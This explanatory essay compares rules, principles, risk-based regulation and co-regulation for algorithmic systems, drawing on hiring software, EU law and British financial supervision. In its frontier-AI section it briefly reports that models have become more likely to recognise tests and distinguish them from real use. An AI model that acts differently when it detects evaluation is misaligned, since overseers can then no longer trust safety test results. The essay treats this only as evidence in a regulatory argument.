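# Principles, rules and co-regulation in the governance of algorithmic systems

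## What do rules, principles, risk-based regulation and co-regulation mean?

An algorithmic system processes data automatically to produce a result, such as a translation, a ranking or a loan decision. Governments can regulate such systems by writing precise rules, or by setting broad principles and leaving organisations to work out what these require. In risk-based regulation, governments tell organisations to match their safeguards to the harm a system might do. In co-regulation, they share the drafting with industry but keep the power to approve and enforce the result. These approaches concern different aspects of regulation, and a single law often uses all of them.

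The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four British regulators (for competition, communications, data protection and financial conduct) coordinate their work, offers a usable definition of algorithmic systems. It uses the term algorithmic processing, meaning "the processing of data (both personal and non-personal) by automated systems". This covers machine learning, where software derives its method from examples, and much simpler statistical models. Some of these systems produce output such as text or video. Others make decisions about people or inform decisions that a person then takes. The forum's examples include spotting fraud in bank transactions and predicting whether a borrower will default. The forum also includes how people collected the data and what they do with the result.

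Suppose a company receives several thousand job applications a year and buys software that scores each CV against the job description and ranks the applicants. Recruiters then invite the people near the top. This can cause harm that nobody intended. If the vendor built the software on ten years of hiring in which managers mostly chose men, it may give women lower scores, and the company may never notice. The DRCF expects many algorithmic harms to arise from this kind of lack of awareness, and adds that buyers often know little about the origins and limits of what they buy.

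### Two European laws

Two European Union laws affect this company. The older is the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, which has applied since May 2018 to the processing of personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person, such as a CV or a score. An organisation that decides why and how to process such data must do so fairly and be able to show that it complies. If the processing is likely to put people at high risk, the organisation must write a data protection impact assessment before it starts, setting out the risks and the measures against them. National data protection authorities investigate breaches and can impose fines.

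The newer law is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force in August 2024 and covers AI systems whether or not they handle personal data. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. It places the heaviest duties on high-risk systems, and the Commission gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example. Lighter transparency duties apply to a further group, and the Act sets no rules for the rest. Most of the high-risk duties fall on the provider, who develops the system, and fewer on the deployer, who uses it. Here the vendor is the provider and the company is the deployer. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law, postponed the high-risk duties for recruitment and other listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because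 the supporting technical standards were late. The GDPR continues to apply alongside the AI Act.

### Rules and principles

A rule is a legal requirement specific enough that people know its content before they act. A principle is a broad requirement whose content emerges case by case. (Economists of law call a principle a "standard", which is easily confused with a technical standard, a specification that engineers write for products and processes.) Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, use traffic law to illustrate the difference. A rule might set a motorway limit of 70 miles per hour, while a principle might tell motorists to "drive at a reasonable speed".

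Rules are more specific than principles. A speed limit is a rule that forbids a particular behaviour, whereas the principle that drivers should travel at a reasonable speed doesn't name one. Under that principle, 60 may be too fast in fog and 75 may be harmless on an empty road at dawn.

Rules and principles also differ in who decides what is acceptable. A legislator who sets a numerical speed limit has to know enough about roads and cars to choose a sensible one. If the law instead requires a reasonable speed, the driver judges first, and a police officer or a court may disagree later. Officials therefore have little discretion in applying the limit and a good deal in applying the principle.

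Rules and principles also differ in when their content is settled. The legislator sets a speed limit before anyone drives, whereas the meaning of a "reasonable" speed is settled only as people drive, and sometimes only at trial. This difference in timing accounts for most of the difference in legal certainty, meaning how well people can predict how officials will apply a law to them. It is also the basis of the economic case for rules, which is strongest where the same situation recurs very often.

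Most real requirements fall somewhere between these ends. "Drive at a speed that suits the weather" is a little more specific than "drive at a reasonable speed", "slow down in rain" is more specific still, and "no more than 60 in rain" is clearly a rule. The line is harder to draw in an example from Schuett and colleagues, who write about regulating the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They suggest, as a possible rule, that developers must evaluate a system for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. This is far narrower than their example of a principle, that such systems should be "safe and secure", but it still lets the developer decide what counts as dangerous and which tests are enough. Only a prescribed test protocol, which they also mention, would remove most of that discretion.

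For this reason, Schuett and colleagues place individual requirements on the scale rather than labelling whole laws. In the GDPR, for example, the duty to process data fairly is a principle, while the duty to report a data breach to the authority within 72 hours is almost as specific as a speed limit. A requirement can also move over time. American nuclear regulators at first imposed specific requirements on power plants, but from the 1990s they shifted towards principles because the detailed requirements had not prevented accidents such as Three Mile Island and were still a heavy burden on operators. Requirements often move the other way where good practice is still forming, since a regulator who does not yet know what to prescribe can start with a principle and add detail later.

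The detail also doesn't have to be in the same document as the principle. A statute can require safety in one sentence, an agency can issue narrower regulations under it, and a standards body can publish the measurements.

### Risk-based regulation

Risk-based regulation scales legal duties or official attention to the likelihood and severity of harm. It concerns how much the law demands and of whom, which is separate from how specific the requirements are. As Schuett and colleagues point out, it can be combined with either rules or principles. A lower speed limit for lorries than for cars is a risk-based rule, and an instruction to take more care near schools is a risk-based principle.

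The label itself is loose. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, finds no agreed definition among scholars or officials, only a family resemblance: somebody defines and measures risks, puts them in order and lets the result guide decisions. Fry takes from Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, two scholars of regulation, a list of the tasks that any such approach involves. Somebody must

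- define what the risk is a risk to, or to whom;
- decide how much of it is tolerable;
- assess it;
- sort cases into categories;
- tie the categories to institutions and resources.

Much of the confusion about the term "risk-based" comes from its use to describe the work of three different actors.

A regulator can use risk to decide where to send its inspectors, while every firm keeps the same legal duties. Fry traces the popularity of this approach to Britain in the 1990s, when policymakers wanted to relieve industry of what they saw as over-regulation and to use scarce staff time where it was most needed. European meat inspection is similar. Farmers and abattoirs exchange information about food risks, and animals that show signs of one undergo further examination. A data protection authority using this approach would inspect a company with thousands of job applicants before a bakery that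 hires twice a year.

A legislature can use risk to sort activities into tiers, as the EU did in the AI Act. The duties themselves then vary by tier, and the legislature decides in advance which types of use, not which firms, belong in each. The DRCF had urged something similar, arguing that risk depends on who uses a technology and for what, not on the technology itself. One respondent to its consultation gave the example of facial recognition, which can be used for police surveillance or to log a customer in to a banking app.

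The European Commission's *Employment* guidance shows how finely the AI Act's tiers divide a single field. Software that filters and ranks candidates for recruiters is high-risk, even if recruiters can override the ranking, because it is the main input to their decision. Software that extracts information from CVs and files it in a searchable database is not high-risk, because it performs a narrow procedural task. A tool that helps a candidate tailor a CV to a vacancy falls outside the recruitment category. All three read CVs and could run on the same underlying model.

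Lastly, an organisation can use risk to calibrate its own safeguards, either voluntarily or because the law requires it. The GDPR's impact assessment is one such legal duty. Australian financial supervision imposes a more elaborate one, which Fry describes as three lines of defence. Business managers identify and control the risks in their own work, a separate group of risk specialists challenges them, and independent reviewers report to the board every year. In such arrangements the organisation itself does much of what is on Black and Baldwin's list, including having a large say in how much risk is tolerable.

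These uses can be combined. The AI Act places recruitment software in the high-risk tier and requires its provider to run a risk management system for as long as the product is in use, identifying risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and estimating how likely they are. The provider then calibrates its measures to those risks. A general preference for working this way, in law or inside an organisation, is called a risk-oriented approach.

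### Co-regulation

Co-regulation concerns who writes the detailed norms, who approves them and who can enforce them. It lies between self-regulation, in which an industry does all of this itself, and direct regulation, in which the state does.

| | Who writes the detailed norms | Who approves them | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The industry | Nobody outside the industry | The industry |
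| Co-regulation | The industry, within goals that a public authority sets | The public authority | The public authority, often with an industry body |
| Direct regulation | The legislature or a regulator | The legislature or a regulator | The regulator and the courts |

The EU institutions first agreed on a common definition of co-regulation and self-regulation in 2003, according to a briefing on the agreement, *Better lawmaking Information Note 2*. *The middle-out approach* (Pagallo, Casanovas and Madelin, 2019) starts from a later version in the 2010 directive on audiovisual media. In the directive, self-regulation is a voluntary initiative in which companies or associations adopt guidelines among themselves and for themselves. Co-regulation adds "a legal link between self-regulation and the national legislator". Without that link, a company that breaks a code risks a rebuke from its trade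 association, or at worst expulsion, and it can avoid even that by never joining.

Many arrangements fit between the two extremes. Pagallo and colleagues cite an eleven-grade scale by the legal scholar Chris Marsden, which runs from unenforced self-regulation, as in the virtual world Second Life, to independent bodies that the government backs with a tax or compulsory levy.

Schuett and colleagues argue against leaving advanced AI to self-regulation, partly because others bear some of the harm from its developers' mistakes. The same argument applies to hiring. A rejected applicant is not a customer of the company or the vendor of its scoring system, and so cannot respond to a bad system by taking business elsewhere.

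Pagallo and colleagues regard the GDPR as a co-regulatory law because of its principle of accountability, under which the legislator sets the goals and each organisation chooses its own measures and must be able to show that they meet those goals. This stretches the term somewhat, since in most cases no authority approves the measures beforehand. The GDPR's codes of conduct fit the definition more closely, because a sector writes its own detailed norms and a data protection authority approves them. The AI Act's counterparts are codes of practice, which the Commission's AI Office helps to draw up, and harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding duties. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) notes that a code of practice brings no such presumption.

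### One company, four requirements

Suppose a legislator worries that the company's software ranks women below equally qualified men. The requirement could take any of these forms, all invented for the purpose:

- As a rule: every twelve months, compare the share of women and the share of men that the software shortlists, and stop using it if one share is less than four-fifths of the other.
- As a principle: treat applicants fairly.
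- As a risk-based requirement: before using the software, assess how likely it is to harm applicants and how badly, and adopt safeguards to match.
- As co-regulation: follow the recruitment industry's code on scoring software, which the trade association wrote and the data protection authority approved and can enforce.

The company can use a spreadsheet to comply with the rule, and an inspector can use the same spreadsheet to check compliance. But software that passes may still mark down applicants with disabilities, whom the rule does not cover. The principle protects them, but it leaves the company to decide whether fairness means equal shortlisting rates, equal accuracy for each group, or hiding each applicant's sex from the software, and these definitions can conflict. Under the risk-based requirement, the safeguards depend on the company's own assessment, so two employers with the same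 software may end up with different ones. One might have a recruiter read every rejected application, while the other does a yearly audit.

The code could contain rules, principles or risk-based requirements. If the association adopts the four-fifths test and the authority approves it, the statute still requires only fairness, but the company has a numerical threshold to apply.

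## When is a precise rule better than a broad principle?

When legislators write a rule, they decide what is acceptable before anyone acts, whereas a principle leaves much of that work for later. Because of this difference, Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards*, rules usually cost more to write, while principles cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the officials who later judge what they did. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, gives the example of a government that wants to keep poisons out of the water supply. It can publish a list of forbidden substances, but it must first pay for studies to decide what belongs there. It can instead forbid the release of "hazardous substances" and commission no studies, but each factory must then investigate its own waste and guess how a court would judge the results.

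The government drafts a rule only once, so the case for a rule grows with the number of times people use it. Dry cleaners and garages all dispose of much the same fluids, and few could afford to study the effects themselves, so Kaplow thinks the government should specify how to dispose of them. A rule for a chemical that hardly anyone handles may never be worth writing.

The choice between a rule and a principle depends on how often people do the thing the law governs, and the number of lawsuits is a poor guide to this. A clear rule may produce almost no litigation because thousands of firms look it up and obey it, while the courts may be full of accident claims that each depend on unusual facts. Kaplow also expects people to comply better with rules than with equivalent principles, because they can find out cheaply what the law requires. Fewer people would cause harm because they wrongly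 think it is allowed, or give up something harmless for fear of a penalty.

### The argument in figures

Suppose a legislature wants to regulate software that scores job applicants. The figures in this example are invented. Writing a rule costs 2,000,000 euros and writing a principle costs 200,000. Each time an employer, an inspector or a court has to work out what the law requires, doing so costs 500 euros under the rule and 5,000 under the principle.

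| Cases | Total cost of the rule (euros) | Total cost of the principle (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,050,000 | 700,000 |
| 400 | 2,200,000 | 2,200,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,500,000 | 5,200,000 |
| 10,000 | 7,000,000 | 50,200,000 |

The rule costs 1,800,000 more to write than the principle and saves 4,500 per case, so it becomes cheaper after 400 cases. If a few thousand employers each check their software once a year, they will pass 400 cases within months.

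But the rule will sometimes forbid harmless software or permit harmful software. If these errors cause an average of 1,500 euros of harm per case, the saving falls to 3,000 euros per case, and the legislature needs more than 600 cases to justify the rule. Above 4,500 euros of harm per case, the rule is never cheaper, however many employers use it.

The adjustment favors the principle because it assumes that whoever applies the principle decides every case correctly. Kaplow doubts this, since judges have limited time and nobody commissions expert studies for a small dispute. Tax codes and many safety regulations distinguish between far more situations than a jury would if asked only for a reasonable answer. A detailed rule can therefore fit individual cases better than a principle that officials apply in a hurry.

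Some principles may be cheaper to follow than a precise rule. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, imagines a manufacturer that wants to dump a by-product in a landfill near houses. If the law requires reasonable conduct, the manufacturer has to study the health risks, the neighbourhood and the alternatives. If the law requires only what is normal in the trade, the manufacturer can look at what its competitors do, which may be cheaper than reading a complicated rule. In hiring, though, a standard based on normal practice could permit discrimination, because most employers may buy software from the same few vendors and that software may rank women too low.

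### What happens when the technology changes

Korobkin adds that principles do better when the right answer to a question changes quickly. A rule might excuse manufacturers from fitting an expensive safety device. If the device becomes cheap a year later, the rule is wrong and must be rewritten, whereas a duty to take precautions that are worth their cost gives the right answer in both years.

At 300 cases a year, or 1,500 over five years, a rule that lasts the whole time costs 2,750,000 euros against 7,700,000 for the principle, leaving aside poor fit. If the legislature has to write a new rule every year, it pays for five drafts and the total rises to 10,750,000. Each new version has to last about 444 cases to pay for itself, which takes about a year and a half at this rate. Leaving the old rule in place saves the drafting costs, but the harm from poor fit then grows every year.

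Rules can still be the better choice in fast-moving fields. As Kaplow points out, governments revise tax codes and environmental regulations all the time, and even a short-lived rule gives people guidance while it is in force. Change also makes a principle harder to use, because employers have to predict how a court will adapt it. And a revision may cost much less than the first draft, since the officials already have their studies and staff. If each of the four revisions costs 500,000, the rule's five-year total is 4,750,000 and the rule is cheaper again.

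The difficulty of updating a rule matters as much as the speed of change. Changing a number in a statute requires a new act of the legislature, while an agency can usually change a number in its own regulations more easily. That is a reason to put the broad duty in the statute and the threshold somewhere easier to amend.

### Rules that catch too much or too little

Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive if it forbids harmless conduct and under-inclusive if it permits harmful conduct. Most rules are both. Diver (1983), in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, gives the example of an American rule that barred anyone from piloting a commercial airliner after their sixtieth birthday. The rule grounded many pilots who could still fly safely and let some younger pilots keep flying who could not do so safely.

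Diver compared the birthday rule with two alternatives. One was a principle forbidding anyone to fly who posed an unreasonable risk of an accident. The other was a set of tables covering age, experience, eyesight, blood pressure and much else. He judged all three on transparency (whether everyone would read the words the same way), accessibility (how easily people could apply them) and congruence (how well the results matched the purpose). The birthday rule is excellent on transparency but poor on congruence. The principle is close to the purpose, but doctors and airlines would disagree about what it meant. The tables might pick out the dangerous pilots accurately, but applying them would take a great deal of work.

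Adding exceptions doesn't solve the problem. An exemption for "reasonably healthy" pilots over sixty brings back the vagueness that the age limit removed. An exemption for those who can lift 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear, but those abilities have little to do with flying. Congress later raised the age limit to 65, but the limit still doesn't account for an individual pilot's fitness to fly.

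Hiring in the United States has a precise rule called the four-fifths test, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The employer divides the selection rate of the less successful group by that of the most successful group, and a result below 0.8 suggests discrimination. Software that shortlists 50% of men and 38% of women has a ratio of 0.76 and fails the test, while software that shortlists 50% of men and 41% of women has a ratio of 0.82 and passes.

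The test is over-inclusive when the numbers are small. Suppose 20 men and 20 women apply and the software shortlists ten men and seven women. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.7, so the software fails, but it would have passed with a ratio of 0.8 if it had shortlisted one more woman. A gap this small may well be due to chance. The test is under-inclusive when the numbers are large. If 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply, selection rates of 50% and 41% leave women with 900 fewer places than men. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large, but the software passes because the ratio is 0.82.

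The agencies foresaw both problems, so the guidelines allow them to treat a smaller gap as discrimination if it is statistically and practically significant, and to disregard a larger one if too few people applied. An employer whose software fails the test can defend it by showing that it measures something the job requires. American courts have mostly treated the four-fifths figure as a rule of thumb.

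Federal agencies used the test in cases against practices that are neutral on their face but disadvantage one group. In April 2025, President Trump ordered them to deprioritise those cases, which weakened the test's legal status. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, however, and the Civil Rights Act of 1964, as amended in 1991, prohibits such practices in employment unless the employer can justify them. The order therefore left rejected applicants free to sue themselves, with the ratio as one piece of evidence.

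### Can a principle be more certain than a rule?

Defenders of precise rules usually give legal certainty as their main argument. John Braithwaite, an Australian scholar of regulation, thinks this argument holds only for simple and stable matters. His *Rules and Principles* (2002) presents this view as a general theory of legal certainty, and *Making tax law more certain* applies it to tax.

Detailed rules cause difficulty in a complicated field because each one has a boundary. Advisers design transactions that fall just outside it, the legislature adds another rule to catch them, and the new rule has boundaries too. After decades of this, a taxpayer can look up any provision and still not know whether an arrangement that satisfies all of them will survive a challenge. Kaplow concedes part of this, noting that greater detail may help people who want to evade a law.

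Braithwaite proposes to reverse the usual order. The legislature would first enact a few principles that bind taxpayers directly, including one against tax avoidance. It would then write perhaps a dozen sets of rules for the most common transactions, in effect as worked examples, and explain how each set serves the principles. If a rule and a principle conflicted, the principle would prevail.

In the hiring case, the principle might forbid software from marking down applicants for reasons unrelated to the job, with the four-fifths test as an illustration. If a product lowered the score of anyone who had taken maternity leave but still achieved a ratio of 0.82, it would be lawful under the test alone. It would be unlawful under Braithwaite's arrangement, and the vendor could tell this before selling it.

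This makes the law more certain for an ordinary employer, who gets a worked example to follow. But an employer close to the legal limit can no longer be sure that a ratio of 0.8 is enough, and may abandon useful software to be safe. Kaplow describes the same reaction to uncertain liability for negligence, of which defensive medicine is the usual example. Braithwaite's scheme also needs judges who will put the principle above the rule. He expects some to go back to old habits, and part of his proposal is about building a shared understanding of the principles among judges, practitioners and the public. Tax lawyers have had much longer to develop such an understanding than people who build and buy hiring software.

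Some uncertainty remains however a rule is worded. Muchmore's *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design* distinguishes uncertainty about the law, about the facts, and about how the law applies to the facts, and concludes that people worry too much about the first. The four-fifths test is about as clear as law gets, but a company may still be uncertain about the facts because it doesn't know the sex of every applicant. It may also be unsure how to apply the test, for example whether someone who abandoned the online form halfway through counts as an applicant.

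### Rules soften and principles harden

In 1927 the US Supreme Court considered what a careful driver should do at a railway crossing. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes thought the answer clear enough to state as a rule: drivers must stop and, if they cannot see whether a train is coming, get out and look. Seven years later Justice Benjamin Cardozo described crossings where getting out would be more dangerous than staying in the car, and the law largely returned to the principle of taking due care. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online guide to legal concepts, uses the two opinions to introduce the debate over rules and principles.

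Korobkin describes how court decisions can turn principles into rules and rules into principles. A law may require landlords to provide "habitable" flats. If one court decides that a flat without heating is not habitable, and the next court treats that decision as settling the matter, the principle now includes a rule about heating. Conversely, judges may excuse a driver who broke the 65 mph limit to avoid a collision or to get a sick friend to hospital. If they excuse enough drivers, the limit comes to mean little more than "drive reasonably".

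The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991) that rules have presumptive force in the legal systems we know best, meaning that officials follow them unless the result in a particular case is bad enough to override the presumption. He later argued that rules and principles converge in use, because people keep making exceptions to rules and inventing tests and checklists for applying principles. The four-fifths test seems to fit this pattern, with its allowances for small samples and significant gaps.

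Cunningham (2007), in *A Prescription to Retire the Rhetoric of "Principles-Based Systems"*, objects for related reasons to calling any complex regulatory system "rules-based" or "principles-based".

Even if a rule and a principle eventually lead to much the same result, the choice between them matters in the meantime. Until a court settles what "habitable" or "fair" means, every landlord or employer has to guess. Kaplow asks why governments wait for the courts, since a court often learns little more from its first case than anyone could have found out at the start, and a proper study would have taught more. The choice also determines who supplies the detail. Schauer thinks the usual arguments that rules provide certainty are overstated, and treats rules chiefly as a way of allocating power.

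### How large firms can shape a principle

If officials decide what a principle means after watching what firms do, a firm may act to get the interpretation it wants. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) models this problem mathematically, using the example of bank capital, the bank's own money that it keeps to absorb losses. More capital makes the financial system safer for everyone, but only the bank knows what holding it would cost.

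In an invented example, high capital at one large bank is worth 10 million euros to the public and costs the bank either 6 million or 14 million. The regulator should require it only if it costs 6 million. With a rule, the regulator must decide in advance and will sometimes be wrong. With a principle such as "take due care", the regulator can wait and see what the bank does.

Suppose the true cost of high capital is 6 million, but adding the capital late costs another 5 million. The bank starts with low capital. By the time the regulator examines it, raising its capital would cost 11 million for a benefit of 10 million, so a regulator that weighs costs against benefits will not require it. The bank saves 6 million, and the public loses a net gain of 4 million. A rule requiring high capital from the outset would have prevented this.

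When there are many small banks, by contrast, no single bank can change the regulator's view of the whole industry, so banks with low costs tend to raise their capital early to avoid paying more later. The regulator can then estimate from their behaviour how costly the requirement is and set a better one than it could have in advance. Kotowski and colleagues conclude that principles are more attractive where compliance costs are very uncertain and late correction is cheap. Even where one firm has some influence, the information the regulator gains may be worth the distortion that influence causes.

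Their result is a theorem about idealised firms that always obey a rule once it exists. Within the model, rules are immune to strategic posturing, but real firms also lobby over the text of rules before anyone adopts them. The advantage of a rule is therefore smaller than the model suggests, though probably not zero, because this lobbying happens before thousands of customers depend on a product. Without a rule, a dominant vendor of hiring software could install a cheap version with no human review across a whole economy and then truthfully tell the regulator that changing it would be ruinous.

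### Principles first for the most capable AI

Few people know what a good rule would look like for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments begin with high-level principles, for example that developers must reduce risks to an acceptable level. They also recommend that regulators and independent third parties supervise compliance closely, and that governments urgently hire people who can do this. In their view, requirements should become more like rules as good practice emerges.

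Under close supervision, a developer might have to submit a safety case before releasing a system. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Regulators would need powers to investigate and to correct what they find, and some might work permanently in the developers' offices.

Schuett and colleagues asked how specific a requirement could sensibly be for each of nine safety practices, and who was competent to write it. Seven of the practices illustrate the range of their answers.

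| Safety practice | How specific | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting information about models | Quite specific | Regulators know what to ask for, and developers have reasons to withhold it |
| Marking AI-generated material | Rather specific | Drafters can adapt standards from other fields |
| Letting outsiders report ordinary software flaws | Relatively specific | Companies already run established schemes |
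| Protecting models from theft | In the middle | Details vary, but national security experts know the threats |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Abstract | Methods differ between models, and developers know their own best |
| Preventing misuse | Quite abstract | The most effective techniques keep changing |
| Checking training data | Quite abstract | The full range of risks is not well understood |

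Kaplow's argument also supports a broad principle here, but for a different reason. A handful of developers releasing a few systems a year generates few cases, so a precise rule is unlikely to save enough to cover the high cost of writing it.

The proposal depends on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if any of them is wrong. The first two, that the risks were poorly understood and changing fast, have held up well since they were made in 2024. In May 2025 the developer Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make biological or chemical weapons, though it had not established that the model would. A rule forbidding models above a fixed level of danger would have required Anthropic to know how dangerous the model was, which it did not.

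They also assumed that safety practices were immature. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A regulator that had written a detailed test protocol into law two years earlier might now be requiring tests that models can recognise.

The assumptions about expertise need more qualification. Schuett and colleagues thought that developers were best placed to invent safety measures, and that regulators lacked knowledge and access and were better at judging a company's practices than at prescribing them. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both described weaknesses that British and American government testers had found in their safeguards. The testers clearly had expertise, at least in testing, but they worked with access that the companies had granted, and neither the British nor the American team was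 a regulator with power to stop a release. The episode fits the idea that officials are better at checking than at prescribing. So does the EU's experience with high-risk systems, where late technical standards helped to delay the duties on recruitment software.

Few people dispute that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI revised its safety framework to allow itself to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is good evidence that developers need supervision, but weak evidence for either rules or principles because, as Schuett and colleagues admit, one can distrust companies to interpret a principle honestly and equally distrust them not to game a rule.

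Their last assumption is that frontier developers are rich enough to live with legal uncertainty. This is still true of the largest. California dealt with the others by limiting the main duties in its September 2025 frontier AI law to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework of their own design, and all frontier developers must report critical incidents within 15 days. This mix of a broad safety duty and a specific reporting duty is close to what the table recommends, but it lacks supervision, since the law gives no official the job of deciding whether a framework is good enough. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more detailed than California's law.

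The work of Kotowski and colleagues raises a difficulty that the seven assumptions do not cover. Frontier AI has a few very large developers, who act before regulators have decided what "acceptable risk" means. Their habits are likely to become the "best practice" on which later rules are based. Schuett and colleagues mention the danger of industry capture and want regulators to build their own expertise. If governments delay this, the eventual rules may describe what was convenient for the developers.

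Schuett and colleagues would lean towards rules where adequate safety measures exist that policymakers can turn into requirements, where people other than the developers can improve on those measures, and where legal certainty is a main aim. In recruitment, outside researchers can test scoring software for bias if they can get access to it, selection rates are easy to calculate, and thousands of employers face much the same question. A rule requiring annual bias measurement by a published method already looks feasible. Deciding which gaps in selection rates an employer may justify probably still needs a principle.

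Principles cost more to supervise than rules, so a government that adopts them to save money has misunderstood them. Ford's *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis* treats the 2008 crisis as a warning against principles without an effective regulator, but does not conclude that governments should rush to write more rules. Britain's financial regulator faced the same criticism.

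## What happened where regulators tried principles, and where they tried rules?

In April 2007 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised most of Britain's banks, insurers and investment firms, announced a "more principles-based" approach. Five months later, savers queued to withdraw their money from Northern Rock, a mortgage bank the FSA supervised, and within two years the government had rescued several other banks.

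### Britain's Financial Services Authority

The FSA gave four reasons for relying more on principles. Detailed rules had not stopped firms from selling people unsuitable financial products. Markets changed faster than rulebooks. Senior managers and small firms could take in a page of principles but not thousands of pages of rules. And firms that focused on a rule's wording could miss its purpose. Politics mattered too, since London was competing with New York for financial business and British politicians advertised light regulation as one of London's attractions.

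Julia Black's *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (2008) describes a smaller change than the announcement suggested. The FSA already had eleven Principles for Business, based on ten that its predecessor had issued in 1992, mainly to assert its authority over the industry's self-regulatory bodies. The FSA cut its money laundering rules to two pages, relying on guidance from an industry group, and trimmed its rules on staff training and commissions. It also offered to confirm guidance that industry bodies wrote, so that firms could cite it in their defence. The handbook still ran to several thousand pages, and EU law limited how much more the FSA could remove.

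The first leaders of the UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA) assured firms that they would not punish a breach of a principle alone. Their successors regularly did so. Black's *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (2010) reports that 30% of enforcement actions rested only on principles in 2006/07, and 44% in 2007/08.

A case against the American bank Citigroup shows why the FSA wanted this power. Five of its traders in London developed a program that sent sell orders for government bonds to several European markets at once. They sold €12.9 billion of bonds within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. The orders disrupted markets for days but broke no rule, because nobody who wrote the rules had imagined such a strategy. In 2005 the FSA fined the bank £4 million and made it give up £9.96 million in profit for breaching two principles, which required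 it to take due care and to control its own affairs.

### Four forms and seven paradoxes

A rulebook reveals little about how officials behave, so Black distinguishes four forms of principles-based regulation:

- In the formal version, the rulebook contains principles, but officials may still apply them like a checklist.
- In the substantive version, officials discuss with firms what a requirement means, judge results, and examine each firm's own controls. They can do this without any principles in the rulebook. British Columbia's legislature passed a principles-based securities law in 2004 that never came into force, and the province's regulator changed its supervision anyway.
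- The full version combines the two.
- In the polycentric version, other people help to settle what the principles mean. Companies on London's junior stock market must each keep a professional adviser, who guides them on requirements such as having "appropriate" governance.

The FSA came closest to full principles-based regulation in its Treating Customers Fairly programme, which expanded on a single principle. Firms had to show that they achieved six outcomes at every stage, from designing a product to handling complaints, and had to send mystery shoppers to test their own sales staff. When some firms offered customer satisfaction surveys as evidence, the FSA objected that people who cannot judge a complicated product may be satisfied with an unsuitable one. The supervision was demanding, although politicians at the time described the British system as "light touch".

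Black also identifies seven paradoxes, which are ways in which principles can produce the opposite of what their supporters want.

| Paradox | What principles can do | What can happen instead |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Leave room for judgement | Officials settle on a precise reading that firms cannot find in the text |
| Communication | State a purpose in plain words | Speeches and guidance pile up until firms lose track of what officials want |
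| Compliance | Let firms choose their own methods | Firms play safe and copy one another |
| Enforcement | Let officials act against conduct that nobody foresaw | Weak enforcement makes the principles empty, and harsh enforcement makes firms demand detailed rules |
| Internal management | Give a firm's compliance staff more influence | Weak compliance departments face more decisions than they can handle |
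| Ethics | Encourage managers to ask what is right | Managers calculate whether they will get away with it |
| Trust | Build trust between officials and firms | The system fails because the trust was not there to begin with |

The compliance paradox undermines the claim that principles encourage innovation. A firm with a duty to treat customers fairly can't be sure its methods are good enough until an official has judged them. If a wrong guess is expensive, the safest course is to copy competitors. Consultants make this easy by selling similar systems to everyone, and Black heard of an "arms race" in which financial firms bought ever more elaborate ones. That evidence is anecdotal, since nobody had yet studied in detail what firms did under the programme. But the same thing could plausibly happen well beyond finance. A company with a general duty to treat job applicants fairly might buy the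 same bias audit as its rivals, even if a different test would suit its vacancies better. The audit would then in effect be a rule for every employer, even though no legislator or regulator had considered whether it was a good one.

The trust paradox is harder to resolve. Firms will use the freedom a principle gives them only if they expect officials to be reasonable about honest mistakes, and officials have to believe that managers are trying to achieve the principle's purpose. Principles can strengthen this trust, but Black doubts they can create it.

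### What the 2008 crisis did to the approach

After the crisis, critics said that the FSA had trusted banks to behave responsibly and that principles had given it an excuse to do so. The case of Northern Rock only partly supports this. The FSA had planned "close and continuous" monitoring of the bank, but its supervisors checked on it only occasionally, and the rest of the organisation assumed that the monitoring was happening. Detailed rules would not have helped without supervisors to apply them.

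The criticism fits the large banks better. Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chair in 2008, told Parliament that regulators had believed markets corrected themselves. Regulators had checked that each bank had procedures and left managers to decide whether the business made sense, while politicians pressed regulators to be less intrusive. The FSA never used the methods of Treating Customers Fairly to assess whether a large bank could survive. Black therefore suggests that the FSA was arguably not principles-based enough.

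That defence is hard to test, because people can say of almost any failed policy that it wasn't properly tried. The intensive programme doesn't have a clear record of success either. British banks later repaid customers about £38 billion for mis-sold payment protection insurance, some of it sold while the programme was running. But countries with more detailed rules also had banking failures, so the crisis doesn't show which approach is better.

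The FSA responded by calling itself "outcomes-focused". It kept the eleven principles but supervised large firms more sceptically and increased its supervisory staff by 30%. Between October 2008 and January 2010, officials interviewed 332 candidates for influential posts in financial firms and rejected 25. Hector Sants, the chief executive, said that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". Black thought this loss of trust might end principles-based supervision.

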